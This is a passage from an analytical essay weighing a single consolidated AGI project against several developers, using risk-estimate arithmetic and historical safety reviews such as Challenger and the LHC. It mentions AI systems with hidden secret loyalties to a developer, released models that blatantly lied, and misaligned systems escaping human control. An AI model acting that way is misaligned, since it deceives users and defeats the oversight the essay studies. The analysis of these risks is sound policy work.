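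The list of major decisions also leaves out some risky ones, such as whether to continue a training run after a warning sign and how freely the project's own staff may use an unreleased model (unless "deploy" covers internal use). A general policy on which safeguards go with which capabilities needs two thirds of the votes. But applying that policy to a particular training run appears to be an ordinary decision, which the United States would make alone.

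The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves another gap. It requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the requirement that the founding members consent. Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent of ownership open to outsiders, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it, and the project counted only ownership that carries votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. That would be enough to order a release alone, which the plan is meant to prevent.

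MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. But if any of nine governments can stop the work, it continues only if all nine agree. If each government wrongly wants to stop a good project 15.9 per cent of the time, at least one will want to stop it 78.9 per cent of the time. The switches are therefore useful against a takeover but would be a poor way to settle ordinary disagreements about risk.

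MacAskill's reason for preferring a coalition resembles the case for taking the median of several estimates. He argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. But his plan weights the votes and gives the United States 52 per cent of them, so the United States always casts the median vote. On ordinary decisions, the coalition therefore gives no more protection than the United States would alone.

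Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends fixed, weighted votes on other grounds. If votes followed population, a country might gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens. One vote per country would give small states far more power per person than the United States, which would be unlikely to accept it. These reasons concern power and feasibility, not who judges risk well. If the nine founders averaged their estimates in proportion to their ownership, they would be equivalent to only about 1.6 independent judges, because the American estimate would carry 78 per cent of the weight.

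### How accurate one project would have to be

A consolidated project can make up for having one estimate if that estimate is good enough. The average of five developers' estimates has an error with a standard deviation of:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5)

An unbiased project matches the average if its own error is no larger than this. A single developer's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the table also shows how much of that error's variance the project would have to remove to match the average. For a project no more precise than a single developer, the last column gives the bias at which it would take a step worth −1 as often as five unbiased developers who can each act alone.

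| Error correlation ρ | Standard deviation needed to match five pooled developers | Share of one developer's error variance to remove | Optimistic bias at which one project is as bad as five acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 80% | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 40% | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 8% | 0.35 |

If five developers' errors are independent, the project would have to be more than twice as precise as any of them to match the average of their estimates. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it would only have to be slightly more precise. But correlation weakens the case for merging when the alternative is five developers acting alone. If their errors are independent, even a quite biased project would take the bad step less often than they would. If the errors are highly correlated, a modest bias cancels the benefit of merging.

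An unbiased judge, however imprecise, approves a harmful step less than half the time, so noise alone can't make one project as bad as five independent developers acting freely. For steps like the one in the standard example, a consolidated project does clearly better than developers acting freely unless it is strongly optimistic. It does better than pooling the developers' estimates only if it is much better informed.

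### Would merging improve the estimate?

In principle, a project that took over five developers' test results could do at least as well as the average of their estimates, because it would have all the evidence behind them. If it had no close rivals, it could also delay a system while its staff developed better tests. Such tests can reduce the errors that developers share, which averaging leaves in place. When developers' errors are half shared, averaging can't bring the standard deviation of the error below 0.71, however many developers there are. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The time to improve tests seems the best reason to expect one project to judge more accurately than five.

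The project might not use its time this way, however. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar's analysis published by their research organisation, Forethought, warns that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Merging the developers' computing power would speed up the work, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it. The analysis doesn't predict which effect would be larger.

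A larger project may also face harder judgments. MacAskill's proposed project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times the size of those that would otherwise happen. The aim is to get far enough ahead that the project can go slowly later, though he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The resulting systems would be less like anything tested before, so estimates of their risk might be worse. If the standard deviation of the project's error rose to 1.5, it would take the bad step in the standard example 25.2 per cent of the time.

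Merging could also reduce the variety of methods. Five companies with five sets of tests might become one organisation with whichever set its managers preferred. Readers of Davidson and Hadshar's post argued about a possible precedent in nuclear fusion. One said progress slowed once supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government funding, which they kept for about half a century. Another replied that the field lacked the necessary magnets and electronics, so centralisation was probably a result of fusion's difficulty, not its cause. The case is inconclusive, but it shows that a single funder's mistake is hard to detect, because nobody can compare the chosen design with alternatives that never got a proper trial.

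The quality of the judge matters too. Another reader of the post feared that an American project launched soon would go to someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. Suppose the project's leader is equally likely to be unbiased or to overrate the value of every step by 1.5. The project then takes the bad step 42.5 per cent of the time on average. With five developers whose leaders were drawn independently at the same odds, and who could each act alone, at least one would take it 93.7 per cent of the time. The fear of a bad leader is therefore a reason to want a second judge with some power to stop the first, but not a reason to let every developer act freely.

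### Rivals abroad

A national project reduces the number of judges only in its own country. Suppose five American developers and one Chinese developer have systems of the same power, with independent errors as in the standard example. If each can act alone, at least one takes the bad step 64.5 per cent of the time. After the Americans merge, two judges remain and the rate falls to 29.2 per cent. That is nearly twice the rate for a single worldwide project, but the American merger still achieves most of the reduction that a worldwide project would.

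Merging the projects brings less benefit if it starts a race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues think that if the United States races for AGI, China might overtake it, the competition might cause a war, and people might lose control of the resulting systems. They also think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American project meant to beat China could help push it into the race.

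Suppose the American and Chinese projects would each take a step they estimate to be mildly harmful, down to −0.5, because letting the other side go first looks worse. Each then has a 30.9 per cent chance of taking the step worth −1. The chance that at least one does so is 52.2 per cent, not far below the 57.8 per cent for five developers who feel no such pressure.

A thief who copies a model's weights also becomes another judge who can act alone. Aaron Scher, the reader who objected to Davidson and Hadshar's narrow definition of centralisation, argues that weights are easier to steal when there are several projects, because a thief needs to breach only the one with the weakest security. In his example, which uses numbers he admits are made up, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project but a 70 per cent chance of stealing from at least one of three, even if each of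 the three is safer than the single project. Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but they also expect a single project to provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and they don't know how the two effects balance.

### Asking again until the answer is yes

Even a project with no rivals can reproduce the unilateralist's curse. Suppose it judges the step worth −1, decides against it, and reassesses it some months later with new tests and new staff. If it assesses the step up to five times, with a fresh independent error each time, and goes ahead at the first favourable result, the chance of a false approval is 57.8 per cent. Five developers acting alone face the same chance, because one optimistic estimate out of five is enough in both cases. A project that reviewed the step every month would approve it within a year 87 per cent of the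 time.

This can happen without bad faith. A refusal is easy to reconsider, but a release may be impossible to undo, so reassessment tends to end at the first approval. Commercial or political pressure to reassess makes the problem worse. Developers already revisit their decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, although the model had changed, so this was not simply a repeat assessment.

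New tests and new staff make each assessment more independent of the last. That raises the risk of a false approval under a first-yes rule, because each review is a new chance for an optimistic error. If the errors in the five reviews had a correlation of 0.9, the false approval rate would be 25.8 per cent.

The project can avoid this by keeping its earlier estimates and weighing them alongside the new one. If five reviews put the value of a release at −1.4, −0.8, −1.9, −0.6 and +0.3, a project that acts only on the latest result goes ahead after the fifth. The average of the five is −0.88, so a project that weighed them equally would still refuse. Old estimates deserve less weight when the system or its safeguards have changed, but the project should then say which change justifies the new answer. A project that is the only judge can drop this rule when it becomes inconvenient, so someone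 would have to hold it to the rule.

### Choosing the best-looking design

A project with a large staff will consider many designs for a system and choose the one that looks best. The value of the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate, which Smith and Winkler (2006) call the optimizer's curse in their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85.

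Like the unilateralist's curse, the effect arises because the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Merging developers does not remove it, because here one organisation makes all the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed, when they corrected some of their figures, that the inflation is smaller when the options' true values differ widely. The best-looking option is then more likely to be the best one.

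Choosing among designs is still worthwhile. Suppose a project considers five, whose true values vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates each with an error of the usual size. On average, the design with the highest estimate is estimated at +0.64 but has a true value of −0.18. That is much better than the −1 expected from a random choice, but a project that trusts the estimate will typically release something that does slightly more harm than good.

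Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In this example, the project should move each estimate halfway back to −1, so it should release a design only if its unadjusted estimate is above 1. The threshold is the same whether the project considered one design or five. But the project has to know what designs of this kind are usually worth, and nobody has a record of that for systems more capable than any before them.

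People who took no part in choosing the design can evaluate it afresh and avoid the inflation without this knowledge. If their errors are independent of the project's and average to zero, their estimate for the winning design will also average −0.18. Separate companies select among their own designs too, so the inflation is not specific to consolidation, but consolidation may remove the people best placed to make the fresh evaluation.

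### Two meanings of "unchecked"

People who call a single project unchecked may mean that nobody makes a second estimate of the risk before it acts, or that nobody could find its mistake afterwards. A project can have one of these problems without the other. A secret government project might get a second estimate from an excellent internal review panel, while nobody outside ever sees the system. A company that publishes a model's weights without consulting anyone has no second estimate, but thousands of outsiders can then search the model for faults.

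If nobody can reverse a harm, only a second estimate made before release can help. Finding the mistake afterwards limits harm that grows slowly, and improves the next decision. Suppose one of five developers releases a harmful system, and each of the other four has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the fault within a month. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 94 per cent. If all four use the same flawed test, that chance falls towards 50 per cent. Even if one of them finds the fault within a month, that may be too late to limit the harm.

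Forethought argues that if a single project had no rivals, fewer people would have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Its main example is a secret loyalty, an undetected tendency in an AI system to serve its developer or a small group. A project could probably hide one more easily if nobody outside it built comparable systems. Forethought concedes that competition could also make secret loyalties harder to detect, because the head of a company in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal them.

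A consolidated project could keep some of these outsiders. Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting it to pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The companies' engineers would then know the models well enough to notice faults, but they would have no say in whether the project trained the next one and would never see its most capable system. Forethought also points out that the project would be sharing models because of a policy, not because it needed to in order to survive competition, so the project or its government could withdraw access.

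### More draws from the urn, or more chances of success

Scher's main argument for fewer projects does not depend on anyone's estimate. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which act as people intend, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, and so a greater chance of a misaligned system. He thinks one misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because attack is easier than defence, so drawing an aligned system three months before someone else draws a misaligned one would not help much. He would prefer a tightly controlled process that inspects each system, uses the aligned ones for safety research, and draws again only when the odds have improved.

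Scher distinguishes this from the unilateralist's curse. His argument concerns repeated risks, each of which might be 5 per cent even if everybody agrees on it. The total risk depends on the number of attempts, not on how many projects make them, so his argument favours fewer attempts. It supports consolidation only if a single project would make fewer attempts, and a project racing a foreign rival might not.

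Davidson and Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that they worry more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. In a further reply, one of them, apparently Davidson, reversed the proverb about the bad apple, writing that "one good apple saves the bunch". A responsible developer could find an alignment method that works for much more capable systems and share it, or prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. It could also show that safe development is commercially viable, which would leave other companies without an excuse for neglecting safety.

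Scher doubted that companies would give valuable discoveries to their competitors, and said he had seen no race to the top on safety over the previous year. But he thought that if companies did share a solution, there was a 75 per cent chance it would meaningfully change the risk. The disagreement was mostly about whether they would share one.

Davidson's reply compares five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40 per cent chance of solving it, and predicts that the five are safer. If each of five projects had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92 per cent, but the chance that all five did would be only 1 per cent. Several projects are therefore much safer if one aligned system can protect the world from the rest (92 per cent against 40), but a single project is much safer if one misaligned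 system is enough for catastrophe (40 per cent against 1). If the projects would all succeed or fail together, both chances are 40 per cent and the number of projects makes no difference.

Which of these is true may change over time. Davidson thought that the good apple would win by a large margin at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. Scher disagreed with this synthesis. If Davidson is right, the advantage of having several developers runs out as systems improve, and a decision to merge made at one stage could be wrong at another.

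In a later exchange, Scher wrote that he had become less confident that customers would punish unsafe products, since companies had released models that blatantly lied and people, including him, had used them anyway. The respondent, again apparently Davidson, agreed but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default. The respondent had become more worried about racing after other conversations, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

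The arithmetic of risk judgments gives this view some support. If two projects can each act alone, the bad step in the standard example goes ahead 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent for six. If the two act on the average of their estimates, it goes ahead 7.9 per cent of the time, half as often as with a single project. People at a second project can also find the first one's mistakes. But if the projects can't restrain each other, the bad step is more likely with two than with one, so in this respect their advantage depends on the decision rule.

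Davidson and Hadshar object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. They fear that a small group inside the project or the government could use it to seize permanent control, and they have seen no plan with checks strong enough to prevent this. They call their conclusion against centralising very uncertain, and it rests partly on a belief that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer false approvals. Better risk judgment would not remove their concern about power, because a project could estimate every danger correctly and still leave a few people in charge of everyone else.

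## Past projects that judged their own catastrophic risks

Weapons scientists, particle physicists and NASA have all judged for themselves the dangers their work might pose to others, as a consolidated AI project would. They used different kinds of review, with very different results.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the first atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb programme, called this "the ultimate catastrophe". He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk igniting the atmosphere, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

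Hans Bethe, another physicist on the programme, soon concluded that it could not happen. In a 1991 interview, which the Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes, he recalled that Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose papers settled the question. All of these people worked for the project, and secrecy kept out anyone else who might have found a mistake.

One of the checks was also limited to arithmetic. The mathematician Richard Hamming wrote in 1998 that, shortly before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, a colleague asked him to check some arithmetic in the calculation of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but doubted the formulas for how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei react, since nobody could have measured this at such energies. The colleague replied that he had only wanted the arithmetic checked.

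The best-known written account is LA-602, a secret report from 1946, a year after that test. In it, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that fusion would add to a heated region of air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. They had no measurements of how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a very high rate. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst point. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced such temperatures. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable.

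Historians usually trace the popular figure of a three-in-a-million risk of ignition to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had exceeded three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Bethe rejected the figure in 1976 and wrote that ignition was impossible. The 1946 report contains a ratio of energy losses to gains, and converting it to a probability would have required judging how likely the physics was to be wrong.

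### The reaction that the bomb designers missed

Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a flawed model.

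The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when struck by neutrons. They treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but the explosion's fast neutrons split it too, which made more tritium and released more neutrons. The designers understood the general theory but had left this reaction out of their model, and nobody who reviewed the prediction corrected the omission.

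The same weapons programme got one famous calculation right and another wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warned against concluding from this that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been 50 per cent, though he also thought the record too poor to stake humanity's future on. Two results give almost no information about an error rate. If each calculation had the same chance of being wrong, then by the usual 95 per cent standard, one error in two would be compatible with any chance between 1.3 and 98.7 per cent.

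The two calculations also treated uncertainty differently. The physicists studying atmospheric ignition made worst-case assumptions about nitrogen and checked whether a reaction could still spread, while Castle Bravo's designers made a best estimate of its yield and allowed too little for anything they had overlooked. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two to four, would have eliminated the smallest safety margin in the 1946 report, but that margin applied only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach.

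Castle Bravo shows that leading experts who knew the stakes could overlook an important reaction. The same kind of error would have mattered most in the argument that a nuclear bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The atmosphere's survival doesn't prove that the argument was sound, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion and nobody would have lived to report any other outcome.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

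Ord and colleagues express this worry as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates a tiny risk gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that should guide a decision is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments like the report's has a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. The total would still be about one in a million if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion.

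Some evidence supports the first of these assumptions. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher, though physics may be more reliable than medicine. The chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw affects the result just as much and is much harder to estimate.

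Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator on Long Island, might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. An influential analysis from 1999 put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

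The case for RHIC's safety turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC began running and too late to influence the decision to switch it on. After correcting for this effect, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider still looked safe.

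A second safety argument helps most if it would fail for different reasons from the first. In the example above, suppose there are two arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and the chance of catastrophe rises to one in a thousand only if both are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. If the flaws have a correlation of just 0.1, the total risk is about one in ten million, fifty times higher than if they were independent.

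Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the overall estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

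The correction matters less for most estimates of AI risk, which are already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny", and adding one in a million to an estimate of 10 per cent barely changes it. But the correction would matter greatly if a developer claimed that its safeguards had reduced the risk to one in a million. That claim would mean little unless the developer could show that its tests and reasoning were almost certainly sound.

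### Who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider?

The Large Hadron Collider, which runs at higher energies, raised similar fears. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, had its safety reviewed twice. Six physicists, most of them from outside CERN, wrote the first review in 2003. They considered strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles, and found no basis for any conceivable threat. Five physicists, four of them from CERN, wrote the second in 2008, and a panel from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then endorsed it.

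The 2008 review relied heavily on cosmic rays. It estimated that their collisions with Earth had already amounted to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. One weakness of the comparison is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably pass straight through the planet, while one made in a head-on collision at the LHC might move slowly enough to stay inside it.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also a co-author of the 2008 review, dealt with this in three stages. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and the Earth would have slowed and trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays long ago. In case both arguments failed, they offered a third based on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly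 would also have destroyed such stars, but astronomers can see very old ones. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each later argument covers the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats such numbers as fragile, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

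Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must stay below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety case has only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent. A physicist might reasonably think that chance is far lower, since an error in the argument would not by itself make dangerous black holes likely. Ord and colleagues reply that somebody should have to argue for such a low figure, and that the safety report alone was not enough.

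The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) observes in *The Black Hole Case* that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, either a career in physics or a fear of falling into a black hole. Nearly 9,000 physicists officially took part in CERN's experiments, and CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there, so a reviewer employed elsewhere could still depend on the machine. The courts offered little help, because CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries and an American judge dismissed a suit against the US government for lack of jurisdiction.

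Physicists mostly replied to critics on the physics. When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in 2008 that the analysis didn't cover one kind of black hole, Giddings and Mangano answered that his scenario was inconsistent. That reply doesn't address Johnson's point about the reviewers' interests, but the evidence partly does, because a white dwarf's age doesn't depend on who pays the astronomer and outsiders could repeat the published calculations. A reviewer with a stake can still influence which dangers the review considers and how hard it looks for flaws. The physicists' own lives were also at risk, which should discourage recklessness but doesn't prevent sincere mistakes.

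CERN started the collider in 2008, and no disaster has followed. The reviewers had no power to stop it from starting. CERN's Council, where each member state has one vote, had that power, but its members had paid for the machine and relied on physicists to tell them whether it was safe.

### Challenger: one agency, several estimates

NASA's space shuttle endangered its crew, not the world, but it left evidence that the physics cases lack: people at NASA made competing estimates of the same risk, and the shuttle later flew often enough to show which were closer. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

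In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

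For the main engines, which did not cause the accident, he listed four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The person with the least to lose from a high figure gave the highest one. If NASA had pooled the four estimates, counting the last as 1.5 in 100, it would have got a risk of about 1 in 220 using the mean, or 1 in 2,100 using the geometric mean of odds. These results differ about tenfold, but both are far higher than management's figure.

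The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was broadly right. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39 per cent if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

Managers had drawn confidence from earlier flights, several of which had survived hot gas eroding their O-rings. On a January 1985 flight, the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor. The run of successes was also weak evidence, because the 24 flights before Challenger's last had a 79 per cent chance of all succeeding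 even if each carried a 1 in 100 risk of failure. An AI company with a couple of dozen uneventful releases would have equally weak evidence that the risk from its next one is below 1 in 100.

Nobody used any of these probabilities in the launch decision, but the managers' confidence prevailed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the forecast the evening before was for about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Managers at Marshall challenged this, and one reportedly said he was "appalled". Thiokol's staff left the conference call for about half an hour. A senior vice president asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and four managers then changed the company's answer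 to yes.

Thiokol gained no new test results in the half hour before it reversed its advice, so this was a quick version of asking again until the answer is favourable. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. NASA had several informed judgments inside one organisation, but the officials with the final say never learned of the most important one, Thiokol's original advice. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known of it.

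The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody thought to invite a NASA safety representative to the conference call, and that none sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the chief engineer at NASA headquarters had two employees who spent less than a quarter of their time on safety, reliability and quality.

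After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget cuts had again left safety staff short of resources, independence and authority. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the board found that this "did not reflect reality".

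The shuttle programme's software testing worked much better. Feynman described a separate group that tested the flight software as a sceptical customer would. NASA judged the software's safety solely by these tests and treated any error found at that stage as serious. Errors had been found there only about six times. He thought the system "of the highest quality", but managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Tests that rarely find errors are easy to cut, though errors may be rare because developers know their work will be tested.

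### Two laboratories that review each other

The United States has deliberately kept two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. For decades they competed, and nuclear tests showed whose designs worked. Since the tests stopped in 1992, the laboratories have relied much more on computer models and on reviewing each other's work.

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a scheme begun in 2008 at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which the NNSA oversees. A laboratory's director can ask a team at the other laboratory to assess a weapon. The team uses its own methods and computer models, including its own account of how plutonium behaves under pressure, and reports directly to that director. When both laboratories reach the same answer from different assumptions,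 they trust it more. When they disagree, they look for the reason, which has settled some long-running disputes about plutonium.

Overall, the study found peer review "healthy and robust" at these two laboratories and a third, Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts. In its best example of an outsider's value, a reviewer from the British weapons laboratory found a mathematical error in a safety system that Sandia's own reviews had missed. In another case, a person with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

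The study also found weaknesses. Staff were moving between the two design laboratories, and officials encouraged the laboratories to share computer codes. Some observers feared this would make the laboratories' errors more alike. Reviewers could not make anyone act on their findings, and the Air Force or Navy sometimes did not make a recommended change, perhaps because of cost. In one design contest, each laboratory criticised the other's proposal in front of the officials who would choose between them. Both designs improved, but the contest left lasting resentment. The scheme begun in 2008 avoids this because no funding depends on the result.

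The National Academies recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep separate design teams with different methods to preserve their independence. But the evidence for the favourable verdict is limited, because the laboratories supplied the examples and nobody measured how many errors the reviews had missed. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, paid for the study, as the National Academies disclosed.

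### What makes a check independent

These cases suggest what a good check needs. Konopinski and his colleagues lacked measurements that might have exposed an error, so a checker needs its own information. CERN's reviewers belonged to a field that wanted the collider, so a checker should have no stake in the answer. Thiokol's engineers knew about the danger but could not prevent the launch, so a checker needs the power to stop or delay the step.

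The standard example shows roughly how much each condition matters. Suppose a project decides whether to take a step worth either −1 or +1, and a checker then makes a second estimate and can veto the step.

| Second judgment | Bad step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Meets all three conditions | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| Relies on the project's information (error correlation 0.9) | 11.5% | 20.2% |
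| Has a stake (overestimates value by 1.5) | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Can only advise (project heeds half its objections) | 9.2% | 22.5% |

A check that fails any one condition loses at least half of its protection against the bad step. The assumed sizes of the failures are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show which condition matters most. The checker's veto, like any veto, also blocks some good steps, which makes it a poor trade-off where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse.

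The real cases score as follows. Some of the scores are debatable, especially those marked "partly".

| Case and checker | Own information | No stake | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere: project physicists | Partly | No | No |
| Castle Bravo | No effective check known | No effective check known | No effective check known |
| RHIC: Tegmark and Bostrom | Yes | Yes | No |
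| Large Hadron Collider: safety reviewers | Partly | No | No |
| Challenger: Thiokol's engineers | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shuttle software: test group | Yes | Partly | Yes, in practice |
| Nuclear weapons: the other laboratory | Yes | Partly | No |

Tegmark and Bostrom come closest to having no stake, but they had no formal role. Thiokol's engineers are rated "partly" because they argued against launching even though their employer depended on NASA's business. The rival weapons laboratory gains nothing by protecting its competitor, but both depend on the same government programme.

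The condition that checkers most often failed to meet was having the power to stop the project. That power usually belonged to people such as the leaders of the bomb project, CERN's Council or NASA's launch officials, who wanted the project to succeed and learned about the risk mainly from the project itself. Giving a checker a veto would help little if the checker came to share that goal and depend on the same information.

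### A few famous cases are not a sample

These cases can show how a check fails, but not how often checks fail. Challenger is famous because it exploded, and the collider because people feared it would destroy the Earth. We would probably never have heard of a review that stopped a dangerous experiment at the planning stage. The people who scored the cases also knew how each one ended, and knowing that an accident followed makes a weak check look weaker.

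The outcomes do not closely match the scores either, because whether disaster follows depends on how dangerous the step was as well as on how well people judged it. The atmosphere survived even though the check was fairly weak, while Challenger was lost although its engineers had good information and used it well.

For risks to the whole world, the record is even less informative. The first atomic bomb test, RHIC and the Large Hadron Collider did not cause a global catastrophe, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three survivals out of three are compatible with a risk as high as 63 per cent each time. The reasons to think the true risks were far smaller come from physics. A better study of checks would start with a complete list, such as every safety review one agency carried out over twenty years, and have people score the reviews without knowing which projects later failed.

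## Pooling judgments while developers remain separate

A consolidated project centralises both building frontier systems and judging their risk, but only the judging has to be centralised to end the unilateralist's curse. Five companies could keep training their own models, with their own staff and tests, while following a shared decision rule on whether any of them may take a dangerous step. Different rules could rely on a vote, an alarm or a licensing body.

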